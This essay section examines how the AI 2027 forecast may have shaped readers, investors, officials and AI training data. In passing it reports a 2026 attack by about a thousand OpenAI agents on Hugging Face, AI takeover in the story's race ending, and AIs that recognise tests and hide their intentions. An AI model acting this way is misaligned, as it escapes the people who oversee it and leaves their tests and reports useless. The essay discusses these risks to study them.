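Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, wrote soon after *AI 2027* came out that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In a conversation with Jessica Dai for Reboot, she complained that the story moves forward like a train, with no point at which even people who work on AI could intervene. She would have preferred the team to explain what drives AI progress and how people could change its direction. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the story depressing,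 and she doubted that this reaction was useful.

Discouraging people could make a bad outcome more likely, because people who think no precaution will work have little reason to take any. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". As the head of Anthropic, he has an interest in persuading people that careful companies can build AI safely, but that doesn't make this effect less plausible.

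Dai points out that not every forecast affects its outcome. Guesses about who would be the next pope did not influence the result. Forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have led some of her supporters to stay at home, though Dai admits that this is an explanation after the fact. A forecast's effect depends on how people naturally react when they believe it. Readers of *AI 2027* may help prevent its "race" ending if they write to their representatives in Congress, or help bring it about if they invest in whichever company is ahead.

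The story contains one clear choice, the committee's 6–4 vote. Huang finds this bleak because whether humanity dies out depends on two people changing their minds. Readers who aren't on such a committee learn little about what they could do. The slowdown ending shows that a decision can change the outcome, but the story doesn't show what an earlier law or treaty might have achieved.

Huang and Dai suggest marking the points where people could have chosen differently, or letting readers explore several branches. Players in a tabletop exercise see what follows from their own moves, but readers of the finished story don't. The proposal is good and doesn't require giving up accuracy. A forecaster can predict what will happen if a government acts and what will happen if it doesn't, and the government needs both predictions to be right. The objection is therefore stronger against publishing a single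 path than against trying to predict correctly.

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He thought policy recommendations would make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to a few powerful people using their influence in private, because there are "no adults in the room". Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the story and the recommendations together. The recommendations came fifteen months later, in *AI 2040*.

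### Investment and the race with China

Marcus supports the *AI 2027* team's aim of slowing the race to build advanced AI but thinks the scenario speeds it up in two ways. First, it is free marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe that AGI is near. Second, its plot feeds the fears of hawks in the United States and China, so both governments give more money and power to the companies that are racing. He adds that it encourages short-term measures such as export controls over long-term research into safer kinds of AI. These effects are plausible, but he doesn't name an investor or official who acted because of the story.

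Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that this worry "does keep me up at night a bit", and that companies would probably use *AI 2027* to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety. But he thinks they would find another justification if the story didn't exist. The foreword to *AI 2027* gives some support for this. It notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so investors could hear such forecasts from the companies themselves.

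His other reply is that the benefits of public awareness are worth the risk. He compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where it would be silly to keep quiet for fear that the driver will accelerate. The comparison assumes that the passengers can get the driver to brake. It also seems to conflict with his claim that the story makes little difference to companies. Both can be true only if the story influences voters and governments much more than it influences companies.

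In a footnote to the foreword of *AI 2027*, the team says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, and adds, "We emphatically are not doing this". The pseudonymous critic se gyges replies in *se gyges response to ai 2027* that people broadly read the story as a recommendation anyway, and as a warning about China more than about unsafe AI. The critic suggests that Alexander's rewriting may be partly responsible, because the thriller plot about an arms race obscures the argument about safety.

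The plot gives this reading some support. In the slowdown ending, the president uses emergency powers to close the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to it. se gyges compares this to an OpenAI business plan, and complains that only American AI has a chance of being aligned in the story, so that making AI safe and beating China become the same goal. Kokotajlo is an unlikely promoter of OpenAI, since he told the Senate that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. But readers may still read the plot this way, despite the footnote about the team's intentions.

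### What happened after officials read it

JD Vance is the best-documented case of someone in power reading *AI 2027*, which he mentioned in an interview with Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

People disagree about what this answer shows. According to se gyges, it shows that the story failed completely, because Vice President Vance still saw a pause mainly as a danger in a race with China. A commenter called this uncharitable, arguing that American policymakers had thought in terms of competition with China for over a decade, so it was a success that Vance didn't reject a pause immediately. But Vance might have given the same answer without reading the story, so we would need to know what he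 thought before to measure its influence.

Supporters can easily mistake the fact that someone famous read a scenario for evidence that it had an effect. In a podcast introduction to the story, Aric Floyd says that "the world sat up and listened", then plays a clip of someone saying they had read the paper. The clip shows that the story got attention, but not that it changed anyone's decisions.

Kokotajlo's testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley is similar evidence. The subcommittee wanted to hear from him, and *AI 2027* probably helped to make him well known, but his five-minute statement didn't mention the story. He relied mainly on recent events, especially an attack in July 2026 by about a thousand OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

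The proposals to slow AI down that followed in 2026 share much of the story's concern. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist. It warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing it. The statement names no scenario. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, explained that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her, even though she kept updating her predictions.

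In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why companies must slow down: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its own employees' access. The essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the employees' statement. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, though he still rejected a general pause.

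These reasons resemble the argument of *AI 2027*, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The company's leaders could see the acceleration in their own work, and the idea of AI improving itself goes back to the 1960s. Reading the story may still have led some of the people involved to recognise the danger sooner or take it more seriously. Interviews about when and why they changed their minds would be better evidence than a search for citations, since people can cite a story to justify a decision already made and can forget one that influenced them. The case for influence is easier to make for Citrini's essay, because the shares it named fell on the next trading day.

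If governments slow AI down and no takeoff happens in 2027, the forecast will be hard to score. In its November forecast, Lifland's team made an exception for a deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would count neither for nor against that forecast.

### Stories in the training data

A scenario might also influence AIs, because companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. A model first learns to predict how texts continue, including stories about machines that deceive people and seize power. The company then trains it to act as an AI assistant. If the model has learned from stories that AIs behave treacherously, it might follow that pattern when it acts as an AI.

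Jasmine Sun raised this worry with Kokotajlo on jasmi.news, suggesting that Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft released with its Bing search engine, might have behaved erratically because it had read fan fiction about crazy chatbots. This is possible, but Sydney's behaviour could have had many other causes, and one case isn't enough to tell them apart.

Kokotajlo answered that nobody should trust an AI whose behaviour depends on whether it has read such stories. He compared such an AI to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board. He thinks companies should likewise remove *AI 2027* from their training data, but still not trust an AI that would have taken over because it had read the scenario.

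This is a good answer to anyone who thinks filtering out stories would make AI safe, but it doesn't show whether the stories add to the danger. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of trying to take over, and stories raise that to 12 percent. Both figures are far too high, but if the company releases the AI anyway, as OpenBrain does in the race ending, the extra two points matter.

Researchers can test the claim by training two models on the same data, but adding many stories about hostile AI to one model's set. Both models should then go through the same safety training, because a difference that disappears after it would matter much less. The researchers would then compare how the models behave in situations that don't appear in the stories. Even a large difference would show the effect of the genre rather than of one scenario. *AI 2027* is a tiny part of what people have written about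 dangerous machines, although the articles and arguments about it add more.

The comparison could also underestimate the effect. Kokotajlo warned the Senate that AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so tests will soon be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. A model that had learned from stories to hide its intentions might do well on the test.

### Do shared stories narrow the options?

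Some researchers worry less about any single forecast than about the assumptions that many stories share. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three influential texts: MIRI's warning about superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies the harms of AI to marginalised communities. They examined the future each text describes, its expected winners and losers, its view of technology, and how much power it leaves to people.

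Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt their remedy. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants communities to have power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories can make other policies seem less realistic. They recommend judging policies by their observed results and adjusting them as evidence comes in.

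The comparison is good evidence about how the three texts are argued, but *AI 2027* isn't one of them. Each text also represents a whole movement, and manifestos are usually one-sided. The three texts propose contradictory remedies, so an official who read them all would see a wider range of policies than someone who read only one. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in laws and government strategies, but acknowledge that they don't know whether the ideas get there through lobbying, the media or some other route. They suggest interviewing the people involved.

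They also describe an earlier study of government documents that comes closer to showing a self-fulfilling effect. In 2022, Bareis and Katzenbach found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argued that this can lock governments in, because governments that have invested money and made promises need AI to deliver. The documents were at least three years older than *AI 2027*, so the story can't have given these governments the idea that AI was inevitable, though it may have strengthened that idea.
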